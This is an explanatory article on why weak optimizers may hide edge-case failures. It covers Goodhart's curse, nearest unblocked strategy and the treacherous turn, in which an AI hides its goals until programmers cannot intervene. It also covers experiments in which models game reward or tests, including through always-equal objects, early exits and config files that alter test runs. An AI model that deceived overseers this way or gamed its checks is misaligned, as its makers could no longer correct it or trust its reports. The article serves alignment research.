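# Why weak optimizers may not show edge-case failures, and the omnipotence test for AI safety designs

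## What are edge-case failures, and who first described them?

An edge-case failure is a bad outcome that an artificial intelligence (AI) system reaches by doing very well on a measure that is slightly wrong. The outcome lies at an extreme of what the system can do, usually one its designers never pictured. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to build AI systems that do what people want. Some alignment researchers hold that such failures appear only once a system can search widely enough to find the extreme options. A weaker version of the same system would then look well behaved, but its designers could learn little from its good behavior.

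An example used throughout the literature, an AI with the goal of making people smile, illustrates the main terms. Such an AI is an optimizer, a system that searches among options and picks those that score high on some measure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described optimizers in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) as systems that hit small targets in large search spaces. The smile-seeking AI optimizes the number of smiles, which is called the proxy and written U. Its makers want people to be happy and live well, which is called the true value and written V. The AI's option space is the set of actions and plans it can think of and carry out. Its search power is how many options, and how unusual ones, it can find, assess and carry out.

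At first the system can make people smile only by telling jokes, answering questions and doing its work well. Among these options, whatever raises U also raises V. After its makers improve it, the system knows some pharmacology and controls some equipment, so it can also give people a euphoric drug or fix their facial muscles in a grin. With far better technology it could turn all the matter within reach into microscopic models of smiling faces, which would count as smiles without involving a happy person. The system keeps the same goal throughout and never malfunctions, but it applies that goal to a growing list of options.

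### Extremes, bans and changes of context

The faces in the last step are tiny because smaller faces leave matter for more of them. If a stock of matter M goes into faces of mass m each, the number of faces is M/m, which is largest when m is as small as the definition of a smile allows. The search therefore pushes size to its limit, even though the goal does not mention size. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* is named after this pattern, the tendency of the highest-scoring option to be an extreme, unintended version of the goal. This is a stronger claim than that instructions are ambiguous, because a system that picks the top scorer should land on an odd reading of "smile" routinely, while one that picked at random among the possible readings would do so only sometimes.

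Giving an AI a limited goal does not obviously prevent edge-case failures. In a second example from Arbital, someone tells an AI to fill a cauldron, which takes four buckets of water. The designers give it a score of 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets and 0 otherwise, so extra water earns nothing. But a system that maximizes its expected score can still go to extremes to make success more certain. It can raise the probability from 99.9% to 99.99% by building helper machines that keep refilling the cauldron in case one of them fails or somebody takes water out, and the workplace still floods.

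An obvious fix is to forbid the bad option by name. The AI may then choose the nearest unblocked strategy, the option closest to the forbidden one that the prohibition doesn't cover. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives the example of an AI whose goal is human happiness. The AI starts by organizing files, telling jokes and helping landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more intelligent, it finds more options, and each time it comes up with a bad plan, the programmers add a penalty to its utility function, which it uses to score outcomes.

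| What the AI plans | What the programmers do |
|---|---|
| Give people heroin | Add a penalty of 100 points for the AI administering heroin |
| Give people cocaine | Add penalties for the other drugs on the prohibited list |
| Research a new happiness drug that is not on the list | Penalize the AI for forcibly administering any psychoactive drug |
| Build a separate system that administers heroin | Extend the penalty to machines in general |
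| Pay humans to administer heroin | Extend it to all involuntary drugging for happiness, whoever does it |
| Run advertisements that persuade people to take heroin | Penalize AIs for persuading humans to use drugs |
| Alter human brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates | Nothing: the AI is now too capable for them to edit against its will |

Before the last row, the AI goes back to taking out the garbage, and the programmers have good reason to think they have finished. They also work under favorable conditions. They see each plan before the AI acts on it, and for most of the story the AI neither deceives them nor resists their edits.

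On round i, the AI has the utility function Uᵢ and chooses an option Xᵢ that the programmers dislike. They add a penalty term Pᵢ to get a new function Uᵢ₊₁, and the best available option under Uᵢ₊₁ looks acceptable. Then the option space grows, and the new best option Xᵢ₊₁ is Xᵢ with the smallest change that avoids Pᵢ. Options similar to Xᵢ score well for the same reason Xᵢ did, and the penalty rules out only the ones that the programmers thought to describe.

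This happens only when the system is searching for whatever serves its goal, the domain is too rich for anyone to list all the neighbors of the banned option, and the designers lack an exact statement of what they want. A designer who bans the center square in tic-tac-toe can be certain that no other square is almost the center, but nobody who bans a euphoric drug can be certain that no similar molecule has the same effect. Chess is rich, but a chess program doesn't need an endless series of patches, because checkmate has an exact definition. Arbital adds that when a law bans a profitable practice, people likewise often move to the closest one that its wording permits.

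A natural reply is that the AI should learn from the bans. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase, is banned from breaking white vases, then breaks a blue one, and so on through the colors. A better robot would infer from the first few bans that it should break no vases. The more ambitious hope is that a system could infer from rules such as "don't vacuum the cat" and "don't use bleach on paintings" that it should not imprison children. The post leaves open whether any set of examples is rich enough for that.

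The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised a different objection in a comment under Arbital's article. He accepted the mechanism but thought it unlikely that anyone would build a system to maximize some quantity subject to a list of ad hoc penalties, because such a design looks hopeless from the start. Yudkowsky replied that the real disagreement was over whether advanced AI systems will take the maximum of anything over a rich space of options, which he expected they would. If they do not, the drug story applies only to a kind of machine that nobody will build.

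The last row of the table shows a context disaster, in which an AI that does good while weak does harm once it gains capability or options. This can happen without deceit, because the best-scoring option in a large space differs from the best-scoring option in a small one. It can also happen through what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named a treacherous turn, in which an AI with unwanted goals behaves well until nobody can stop it from acting on them.

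The option that scores highest on a proxy tends to lie at an edge of the option space, so if designers ban one edge, the search moves to another. A weak system can reach only a few of the edges, so the bans seem to work until the system gets stronger.

### From Hibbard's proposal to Arbital

The smile example began as a caricature of a real proposal. Bill Hibbard (2001), a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made the proposal in *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for the magazine *Computer Graphics*. He suggested building simple machines that learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then hard-wiring the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Hibbard was more alert to the danger than later retellings suggest. He rejected fixed laws for robots because of the prospect of "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes",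 and he warned that a machine maximizing average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people.

Yudkowsky replied on a mailing list in May 2003, in a message preserved in Hibbard's answer, *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003). Yudkowsky wrote that a drug that produces euphoria would satisfy Hibbard's criterion, and so would enormous numbers of tiny mannequins. He argued that the design would appear to work for as long as the AI lacked the physical ability to replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the fight. This describes both routes to a context disaster, more than a decade before the term appeared. Hibbard answered that a truly intelligent mind would build a rich model of human happiness, in which family, freedom and meaningful work add to happiness and drug addiction detracts from it. He compared this to the way a baby's simple pleasure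 in warmth and milk grows into love for its mother.

In a 2006 draft of his chapter, Yudkowsky replaced the mannequins with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces." Hibbard objected in *Re: Two draft papers* (2006) that a superintelligence would recognize human expressions better than people do and would not be fooled. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he argued more sharply that the scenario needs an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley-face from a human face.

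Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, answered that telling two things apart is a different task from classifying them as someone intended. An AI can know that a molecular smiley is not a human face and still have a learned goal that counts it as a smile, because training photographs that contain no such object are compatible with either classification. This resolves the alleged contradiction, but it does not show that a real learning system would misclassify the smiley, which depends on how the system generalizes. Yudkowsky's second argument does not require misclassification. Even an AI that learned exactly which human expressions count as smiles could get more of them by wiring faces into permanent smiles than by pleasing anyone. It would seem to work properly during its "childhood", when it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers. Hibbard's fuller criterion, which includes voices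 and body language, makes frozen faces less of a worry but does little about the drug.

Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, later withdrew the proposal for a different reason, which was that the AI would maximize its reward by modifying people to make them easier to satisfy. Hibbard still considered the smiley-face argument mistaken and now called it moot. Yet the error he admitted is the same kind of failure, because altering people is an extreme way to score well on the measure that only a sufficiently capable system could use.

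Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the idea to a wider audience under the name "perverse instantiation". The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 12* explains that this happens when an AI does what its makers ask, but the easiest way to do it turns out to be unforeseen and destructive. Bostrom also uses the smile example. As retold in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the AI paralyzes people's facial muscles into permanent smiles.

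In November 2014 Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, gave the most general statement of the mechanism in *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014). He wrote that when a system optimizes a function of n variables but the objective depends on only k of them, with k smaller than n, it will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad. The remaining variables don't always go to extremes, because one with no connection to the objective can stay anywhere. A variable goes to an extreme when moving it frees something the system can use for its objective, as shrinking each face frees matter for more faces.

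The names now used in this literature come largely from Arbital, a site of explanatory articles. Yudkowsky wrote much of its material on alignment between about 2015 and 2017. Arbital describes edge instantiation as a special case of Bostrom's perverse instantiation and adds the claim that the problem is hard to patch, though not that it is unsolvable.

### Two premises

Edge instantiation is dangerous only if intelligence does not bring good goals with it. Arbital therefore assumes the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. Yudkowsky (2015), in *The Value Loading Problem*, defends it with David Hume's observation that statements about how the world is do not by themselves imply statements about how it ought to be. For a mind that prefers a flourishing civilization to a universe of paperclips, one can describe another with the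 same knowledge and the opposite preference, and no fact about the world would correct it. A smile-maximizer that became more intelligent would thus understand better that its makers hated its plans, but would gain no reason to drop them.

The other premise is that human values are too complex to write down in full. If they were simple, designers could state them exactly, and the most extreme solution would be the best one. Arbital's *Complexity of value* starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake, including health, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure, and argues that the items do not reduce to one another. Freedom can seem to reduce to happiness while an AI has little power, because an AI that cares only about happiness might give people more freedom to make them somewhat happier. A powerful one would find a more efficient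 way to make people happy, and they would lose that freedom. The article adds that value is fragile, since an AI given 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of a good life might achieve none of the value, rather than 95% of it, if the missing bytes contained the requirement that somebody be conscious to live the life.

This second premise is less secure than the first. Arbital concedes that nobody can establish it definitively without first settling what makes something valuable. The premise also covers only goals that designers specify directly, so it leaves open indirect methods in which an AI learns what people want or asks them when in doubt.

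There are two claims here, one empirical and one practical. The empirical claim is that weak systems may show few or none of the edge-case failures that the same design would produce with more search power. Yudkowsky wrote in 2015 that the algorithms of the time were too weak to exhibit most of the foreseeable difficulties, so there was no way to test solutions to them. The practical claim is that engineers should not rely on an AI's limits for safety, and should ask whether it would stay safe if it knew everything and could bring about any outcome. This question is known as the omnipotence test. Neither claim entails the other. An engineer might expect most failures to show up early and still prefer designs that do not rely on weakness, or might accept that failures can stay hidden but think the test is a poor way to look for them.

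## Why might a weak optimizer never run into them?

Arbital's *Context disaster* offers three explanations for why a flaw that was in the goal from the start might stay hidden until the system gets stronger. Two are already familiar: the stronger system has more options and the highest-scoring one is worse, or the system makes a treacherous turn. The third is that heavier computation may send some part of the system down a path it never took before.

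### Three routes to a context disaster

The effect of a wider option space is easy to state in symbols. Let Π₁ be the set of policies, or plans of action, that the AI can understand and invent while it is weak, and let Π₂ be the larger set it has later. Let π₁ be the policy in Π₁ with the highest expected U, and π₂ the policy in Π₂ with the highest expected U. Finally, set V to 0 for the outcome in which nobody runs the AI at all, so that a positive V means people are better off for having run it. The disaster is then

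E[V | π₁] > 0 and E[V | π₂] < 0,

where E[V | π] is the true value people can expect if the AI follows policy π.

The good policy π₁ is still available in the larger set and would do as much good as before. The AI drops it only because another policy, π₂, now scores higher on U. Adding policies to a set can never lower the highest U in it, but the policy with the highest U may now have a lower V. In the smile example, π₁ is doing useful work for people, and π₂ is filling the galaxy with tiny faces.

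The treacherous turn takes more steps. In Arbital's version, the AI first discovers that it can produce smiles by tickling people with simple robots, and the programmers edit its goals to stop this. Later it reads about heroin and sees that the drug would produce far more of what it counts as happiness. Remembering the edit, it predicts that the programmers would edit it again if it tried to use heroin, and that the edited successor would produce much less happiness by its present measure. The best plan by that measure is therefore to leave heroin alone for now, behave in whatever way most reassures the programmers, and wait until they can no longer intervene.

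Once the AI knows enough about its programmers, concealment is the policy in Π₁ with the highest long-run U, so the AI needs no separate urge to deceive anyone. It does need a goal that extends into the future, a fairly accurate model of the people watching it, and some expectation that its position will improve. An AI that cared only about smiles in the next minute would use heroin as soon as it could, and give itself away.

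Arbital distinguishes the two routes by comparing the programmers' forecast of V with the AI's. The two forecasts differ in one place.

| Forecast of V | Wider options | Treacherous turn |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers' early forecast for π₁ | Above 0 | Above 0 |
| AI's early forecast for π₁ | Above 0 | Below 0 |
| AI's later forecast for π₂ | Below 0 | Below 0 |

When the cause is only a wider option space, neither the AI nor its programmers know about the coming failure, so reading the AI's thoughts early on would not reveal it. In a treacherous turn, the AI already knows that the long-run outcome will be bad by human standards, so reading its thoughts could reveal this, although the AI has a reason to hide it. The programmers may be accurately observing that the AI behaves well before it turns, and their only mistake is expecting that behavior to continue.

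Arbital calls the third route "revving into the red" and uses it for cases the other two don't cover. One example is an AI that favors simple hypotheses about the universe and puts no upper limit on how much an outcome can matter. While weak, it considers only ordinary hypotheses and acts sensibly. With more computing power, it starts to consider exotic ones in which unimaginably many lives depend on its next move. Each is extremely improbable, but the stakes grow faster than the probabilities shrink, and soon the exotic hypotheses determine all its decisions. The AI has gained no new tools and is hiding nothing. Another example is a system that searches over its own internal procedures and, given enough computation, produces one that pursues its own goals.

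This third category is the least developed. Its examples mostly concern idealized designs, and nobody has given a general account of when to expect it. The case for hidden failures depends mainly on wider options and concealment, and the arithmetic below concerns wider options.

### One option in a million

Suppose that one option in a million scores higher on U than all the others and is disastrous. A system samples n options at random and takes the highest scorer. Each draw misses the disastrous option with probability 1 − 10⁻⁶, so the chance that at least one of the n draws hits it is

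1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ.

Since the disastrous option outscores everything else, the system chooses it whenever it finds it.

Suppose the proxy is exactly right about every option except the disastrous one, which has a V of −100. The other options have values of V spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the best of n of them is worth n/(n+1) on average. This gives the following results.

| Options sampled (n) | Chance of disaster | Average V when no disaster occurs | Average V overall |
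|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.9999 | −0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 0.999999 | −62.8 |

The overall average improves with more search until about 100 samples, where the disaster happens in one run in 10,000. At 10,000 samples, the risk of disaster cancels the entire benefit of searching, although 99 runs in 100 still go almost perfectly. An engineer who judged the system by a typical run would see it keep improving throughout.

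In the toy case, the chance of disaster grows in proportion to n until n gets close to a million, with no threshold. The risk seems to appear suddenly only because people notice a 1% risk more readily than a 0.01% risk. The total number of draws matters more than the strength of any single search. A million runs of the weak system with n = 100 examine 100 million options and should produce about 100 disasters. A weak system that enough people use will therefore show this kind of failure, provided each run samples afresh. If every run examined the same 100 options, a million runs would reveal no more than a single run would.

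*Optimization Amplifies*, an essay by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, makes a similar point with bell curves. A random draw from a standard normal distribution exceeds 4 about once in 32,000 tries, but a search that picks the largest of a million draws will almost certainly find a value above 4.

Garrabrant's other example concerns the precision of the goal. Suppose a search draws numbers uniformly from between 0 and 1 and picks the one furthest from 0.499. Because 1 is slightly further away than 0, the chosen number is in the upper half with probability 1 − ½(0.998)ⁿ, where n is the number of draws. For a weak search with ten draws, that is 51%. If an error of 0.002 moves the target to 0.501, the probability falls to 49%, and it would take thousands of trials to tell the two goals apart. For a strong search with 10,000 draws, the same error changes the result from almost always a number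 close to 1 to almost always a number close to 0.

Real optimizers rarely sample at random. Many improve a solution step by step, and some reason about what would score well, so they can reach a rare option much sooner than the formula suggests, or later. For these optimizers, n is the number of options the search effectively covers.

### Why selection favors error

Most real measures are slightly wrong about nearly every option, unlike the proxy in the toy case, which is wrong about only one. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) examines decision-makers who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. Even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning that the errors for any given option average out to zero, the chosen option tends to turn out worse than its estimate, because picking the highest estimate favors options whose errors happen to be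 positive.

In their simplest case there are three options, all truly worth 0, and each estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision-maker expects 0.85 and gets 0. The gap grows with the number of options, to about 2 for 30 options and nearly 4.9 for a million. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) takes the figure for 30 options from Russell's AI textbook.

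The optimizer's curse weakens as the options' true values get further apart. Smith and Winkler's original figures understated the curse. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) puts the average disappointment at 0.54 when the three true values are one standard deviation apart, and at 0.07 when they are three apart. In the second case, the decision-maker picks the best option 98% of the time.

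If all the estimates are equally noisy, choosing the option with the highest one may lead to disappointment but not harm, because that option is still the best bet. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* shows how unequal noise changes this. Suppose five options are each worth $10, and their estimates have errors with a standard deviation of $2. Five others are each worth −$20, with a standard deviation of $100. One of the bad options has the highest estimate about nine times in ten. With only one option of each type, this happens less than four times in ten. Going from two options to ten lowers the average value of the chosen option from about −$1.50 to about −$17, because the extra options mostly give large errors more chances to produce the highest estimate.

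Smith and Winkler proposed a remedy based on Bayesian statistics. The decision-maker starts with a prior, an assumption about how true values are spread, and treats each estimate as imperfect evidence. This lowers high estimates, especially the noisiest ones. Somebody who knew about the $100 errors would discount those five options heavily and choose one of the others. Arbital objects that this requires the prior and the assumed error sizes to be right, and that a wide enough search will find options where they are wrong. The objection is sound, but the remedy still helps because a better prior leaves fewer and smaller errors to find, so the search has to be stronger before it does damage.

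Yudkowsky coined the name "Goodhart's curse" for the combination of the optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law. The law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. IBM once paid its programmers by the line of code, which gave them a reason to write long programs. The same problem applies to an AI's goal. Since U = V + (U − V), an AI that searches for a high proxy value U is also searching for a high U − V, the amount by which the proxy overstates the true value V. This happens even if the AI doesn't know V or want to thwart it.

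Learning more about the world removes some of these errors, but it can also remove a safeguard. Suppose the designers tell an AI to pursue a target T, defined by a formula about human brains, and hope that T matches V. At first the AI knows little about brains, so its estimate of T is uncertain. It treats people's behavior as evidence about T, so it pays attention when somebody shouts at it to stop. Later it scans a brain in detail and finds that T, as written, is highest when people receive heroin. Its estimate of T is now accurate, and it learns nothing new from the shouting. The definition was wrong from the beginning, but according to Arbital, the AI's early uncertainty kept it away from the region where the mistake mattered.

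### When more search still helps

Goodhart's curse can suggest that any imperfect proxy must fail under enough search. That is false, and Arbital credits Garrabrant with a simple counterexample. Let U = V + X, where X is the error, and let V and X be independent standard normal variables. Given that U equals some number u, there is no reason to attribute more of it to V than to X, so each accounts for half on average:

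E[V | U = u] = u/2.

A search that finds a higher U therefore also finds a higher V. Taking the best of n options gives these averages:

| Options sampled (n) | U of the winner | V of the winner | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The optimizer's curse gets worse with each row of the table, because the proxy overstates the winner's value by a larger amount. But people also get more of what they want, so a designer who stopped at 100 options would miss some of that gain.

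Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal variables. When U increases, V increases by Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)) times as much. If the error has nine times the variance of the true value, V rises by a tenth as much as U. This fraction can be small but is never negative. But when the researchers optimized language models against a learned measure of quality, their stand-in for true quality rose and then fell. As they point out, independent normal noise cannot produce that curve, so there must have been some other kind of error.

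In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish several kinds of error, including "regressional" error, which comes from plain noise and which they consider unavoidable with any inexact measure. In "extremal" error, the relationship between proxy and goal changes when the proxy takes extreme values. Somebody may have fitted too simple a curve to ordinary cases, or different rules may apply at the extremes. Gao and colleagues give the example of a measure trained on answers where the longer ones are better. It rewards length without limit, although extra length eventually stops improving the answer.

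#### Heavy tails

The shape of the noise matters as well as its size. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Human height has a light tail, so nobody is ten times as tall as the average person. Financial returns have a heavy tail, so a single day's return can outweigh those from years of ordinary days.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a search that keeps only options with U above a threshold t, as t rises without limit. V and X are again independent. The paper proves that if the error X has a heavy tail and V has a sufficiently lighter one, the average V of the remaining options falls back to that of a random option. If X has a light enough tail and V has no upper limit, the average V grows without limit.

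A very high sum of value and error can arise in several ways, and the most likely way accounts for most cases. When the error has a heavy tail, one enormous error is much more likely than an unusually good option, or than a moderately good option with a moderately large error. The options that clear a very high threshold are therefore ordinary ones with enormous errors.

For example, let V be a standard normal variable, and let the error exceed any number x above 1 with probability 1/x². A random option has an average V of 0. Among options with a proxy score U of at least 3, the average V is about 0.8, so a modest search helps. The average drops to about 0.2 among options with U of at least 10, and to about 0.02 among those with U of at least 100. The weak search therefore finds options that are better for people on average than the strong search does, even though both use the same proxy.

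The outcome depends on whether the error is much more likely than the true value to produce extreme values, so a heavy tail on the error is not enough by itself. The argument for u/2 assumes only that V and X are independent and have the same distribution, so it also works when both have equally heavy tails, as long as their averages are finite.

#### From no gain to harm

In the title of Kwa and colleagues' paper, "catastrophic" means only that the search ends up achieving nothing, and V returns to its starting level without going below it. Kwa and Thomas explained in an earlier post on the same result, *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, that unlimited harm does not follow from their assumptions. They assume that errors are independent of V, which rules it out. An option with a higher V needs less of a boost from error to clear any given threshold, so the options that clear it can't be worse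 than average.

Harm occurs only when errors go together with low V, as in the smile example. Matter that the AI turns into tiny faces can't be used for anything people need, so the options with the largest errors are also among the worst. In the one-in-a-million case, too, the one large error belongs to the one terrible option. The result therefore still reverses, even though the scores all lie within fixed limits and so have no heavy tails.

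El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, draw a similar distinction in different terms. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimization becomes useless and strong when it becomes harmful, and they prove that which one applies depends on the tail of the error. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that the goal and the error are independent. They found that dependence does not change the nature of the effect if both have light tails. They also constructed a case with a heavy-tailed error in which too much optimization does harm.

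Kwa and colleagues show that light-tailed errors don't guarantee that the average V keeps growing as the threshold rises. In their counterexample, V is a standard normal variable, and the proxy is exactly right about every option whose V lies outside the range from −1 to 1. Options within that range have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. The errors have light tails and average zero for every value of V. As the threshold rises, though, nearly all the options that clear it come from the middle range, so their average V levels off at no more than 1. If the light-tailed errors were independent of V, the average would keep growing.

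The same researchers tried to find out which kind of tail real proxies have. They looked at two reward models, the learned scoring systems that developers use to train language models on human preferences. For one of these, Starling 7B-alpha, they scored 16,000 texts that a language model wrote, and the scores looked roughly normal. Random sampling is a poor way to study the far end of a distribution, so they also ran a directed search for high-scoring strings of text. They found no evidence of a heavy tail but could not rule one out, because there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings of the length they used.

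If the errors of such models are light-tailed and independent of quality, they should not make quality fall the way Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, meaning that the features that earn undeserved reward also make the text worse. They mention other possibilities, including heavy tails that a better search would find.

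Arbital conceded that nobody had yet written out convincing conditions for Goodhart's curse. Later theorems supply some of them, and they support the argument for hidden failures in more than a single odd case, though not for every imperfect proxy. Whether more search helps depends on the far tail of the error distribution and on how error and value are related there, and a weak search gives little information about either.

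### Rare options and unreachable ones

In every example with random sampling, a weak search has a small chance of finding the bad option. Other bad options are entirely out of its reach. An AI without any concept of a molecule cannot plan to build molecular faces, and a program that can only label photographs cannot give anyone a drug. The chance of finding such an option is zero instead of one in a million. Since 1 − (1 − 0)ⁿ is zero for every n, even a billion runs of the weak system would not produce the failure. In the policy-set formula, the option is missing from Π₁.

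An option may be out of reach because the system can't represent it, lacks the tools to carry it out, or can describe it but can't tell that it would score well. Some of these limits depend on the system's current tools and surroundings, so engineers can remove them without changing the AI itself. For example, a model that can't administer drugs today can do so tomorrow if somebody connects it to a pharmacy's ordering system.

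A weak optimizer could complete a long plan, but it almost never will. Suppose a harmful plan has 20 steps, all of which must go right. A system that gets each step right half the time completes the plan about once in a million attempts. At 90% per step it succeeds 12% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. A gradual improvement in skill therefore takes the plan from almost never succeeding to usually succeeding, even though the set of conceivable plans stays the same.

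Whether designers get a warning also depends on whether the failure has milder forms. The smile-maximizer could stretch somebody's face with robotic fingers, or draw cartoons of smiling people, long before it could do anything terrible. Either would reveal that it was pursuing something other than happiness. Arbital accepts these as early signs, provided the programmers recognize them as small versions of a later disaster and don't just find them cute.

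The order in which the AI acquires its abilities can deprive its programmers of a warning. If it gains access to heroin before it understands them, it uses the heroin and they find out. If it understands them first, it holds back, and the flaw stays hidden. But hiding a goal well takes skill, and a system still learning to deceive may do it badly enough to be caught, unless it becomes good at deception before it has a reason to try. Failures caused by heavier computation may give less warning, since an AI that has never considered an exotic hypothesis does not act on it at all.

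Weak optimizers can still show edge-case failures within the options they have. Kwa and colleagues recall an AI from 2016 that learned to play a boat-racing video game and got a high score without finishing the course. It had very little search power by present standards, but the game was small enough for it to find a flaw in the scoring.

A weak optimizer cannot run into a particular failure if the harmful option lies outside what it can represent, evaluate or carry out. The same is true if it could reach the option but always searches the same small set that doesn't contain it. If it samples widely and the option is merely rare, it will seldom run into the failure, but enough runs will eventually produce it. The hardest failures to anticipate are those whose mild forms are also out of reach, or that the AI has learned to hide by the time it could show them.

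## Do experiments show failures that start only above some level of capability?

In several experiments, small models behaved acceptably, but larger ones trained on the same goal found an exploit and switched to it. In others, the failure grew smoothly with capability, and in some of the most recent, stronger models failed less often than weaker ones. Nearly all of this evidence concerns reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in how people measure success. Most of it involves reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn reward.

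Researchers may measure capability by a model's number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), the length of its training, the number of answers it can choose from, or its score on a general test. A failure can depend on one of these measures and not on another.

### Sudden failures

The best-known evidence for a threshold comes from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They used four simulated settings: highway traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxies for the true reward across these settings, trained agents on each proxy, and then scored the agents on the true reward. They mainly varied the agents' number of parameters, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000 depending on the setting.

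For five of the nine proxies, larger agents earned less true reward. In four of those five, the drop was sharp and came with a new kind of behavior, which the researchers called a phase transition. In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled some of the cars merging onto a highway. The true goal was short commutes, and the proxy was a high average speed. Small networks merged their cars and slowed the other traffic a little. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, so the far more numerous cars already on the highway never had to brake. This raised the average speed but left the passengers on the ramp stuck.

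The threshold claim predicts this kind of result, but the experiment supports it less strongly than it appears to. The collections of trained agents that Pan and colleagues released contain only 10 to 23 agents per proxy, and with so few, a steep but continuous decline could look like a jump. The highway proxy was also the only one that correlated negatively with the true reward, so a designer who compared the two might have become suspicious early. In the diabetes setting, the larger agents "failed" by giving more insulin, which lowered the patient's medical risk but cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. Whether that counts as a failure depends on whose goal is treated as the true one.

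The type of capability mattered too. In Riverraid, a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth flying did no harm as the networks got larger. But when the researchers trained an agent on it for longer, the true reward rose and then fell. In the traffic setting, when they gave agents finer control over acceleration, the true reward fell while the proxy reward stayed about the same. A safety test that varied only model size would have missed both effects.

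In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) found a similar pattern in language models. They trained models on programming problems and rewarded them for passing an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes. A program could return an object that compares as equal to any value the test checks for, exit early, or add a configuration file that changes how the tests run. They used a complete set of tests to measure whether the program worked, and counted it as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the incomplete tests and less than 10% on the complete ones.

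After the same amount of training, the share of hacks was 8% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% for one with 7 billion and 65% for one with 14 billion. Beigi and colleagues call this threshold-like, but three sizes are too few to tell a threshold from a steep curve. Even the smallest model gave ample warning, since anyone who checked a hundred of its programs could expect to find about eight hacks.

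In the same experiment, the 14-billion-parameter model began hacking frequently around step 164 of training. Its score on the complete tests peaked at 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%, while its score on the flawed tests climbed to 86%. *Countdown-Code* (2026) also trained models on tasks with an exploitable score. Cheating began in two models when the true reward stopped rising and in two others when it dropped. A drop could just be the effect of cheating, but the plateaus suggest that training reinforces honest work as long as it keeps raising the score, and that exploits take over when those gains run out. *SimHack* (2026) forecasts the onset before training starts, so even a sudden onset can be predictable.

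In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played text games that contained an exploit. In one setting, GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro used the exploit, while Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5 never did. It often took the first three models several games to discover it, and after that they almost always used it again. This fits the idea that a failure appears only once the search finds it. But the five models differ in training as well as ability, and each had only 20 runs. A model that hacks in one run out of ten would show no hacks in 20 runs about 12% of the time, so some apparent thresholds may only reflect low rates of hacking.

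### Failures that grow smoothly

Gao and colleagues observed that true quality rose and then fell without any sudden jump. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. They then optimized a language model to score well on the smaller models. In one version, the language model wrote n answers to each question, and the researchers kept the one that a smaller model scored highest.

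The researchers measured optimization by how far the chosen answers had moved from the model's ordinary output. They used a statistical distance called KL divergence, which for the best of n answers is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Writing d for the square root of this distance, they found that the true quality R, measured from a starting level of zero, followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants for a given imitation. Quality rises until d reaches α/(2β), then falls, and is back at its starting level when d reaches α/β. For example, if quality peaked at the best of 32 answers, the whole gain would be gone at the best of about 60,000, because d is then twice as large. The constants changed smoothly with the size of the imitation.

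Gao and colleagues chose this formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it with searches of up to 60,000. So in this setting, the results of weak optimization did predict those of strong optimization. The forecast required measurements of true quality, which a computer supplied. A developer who has to pay people to judge answers can afford far fewer measurements.

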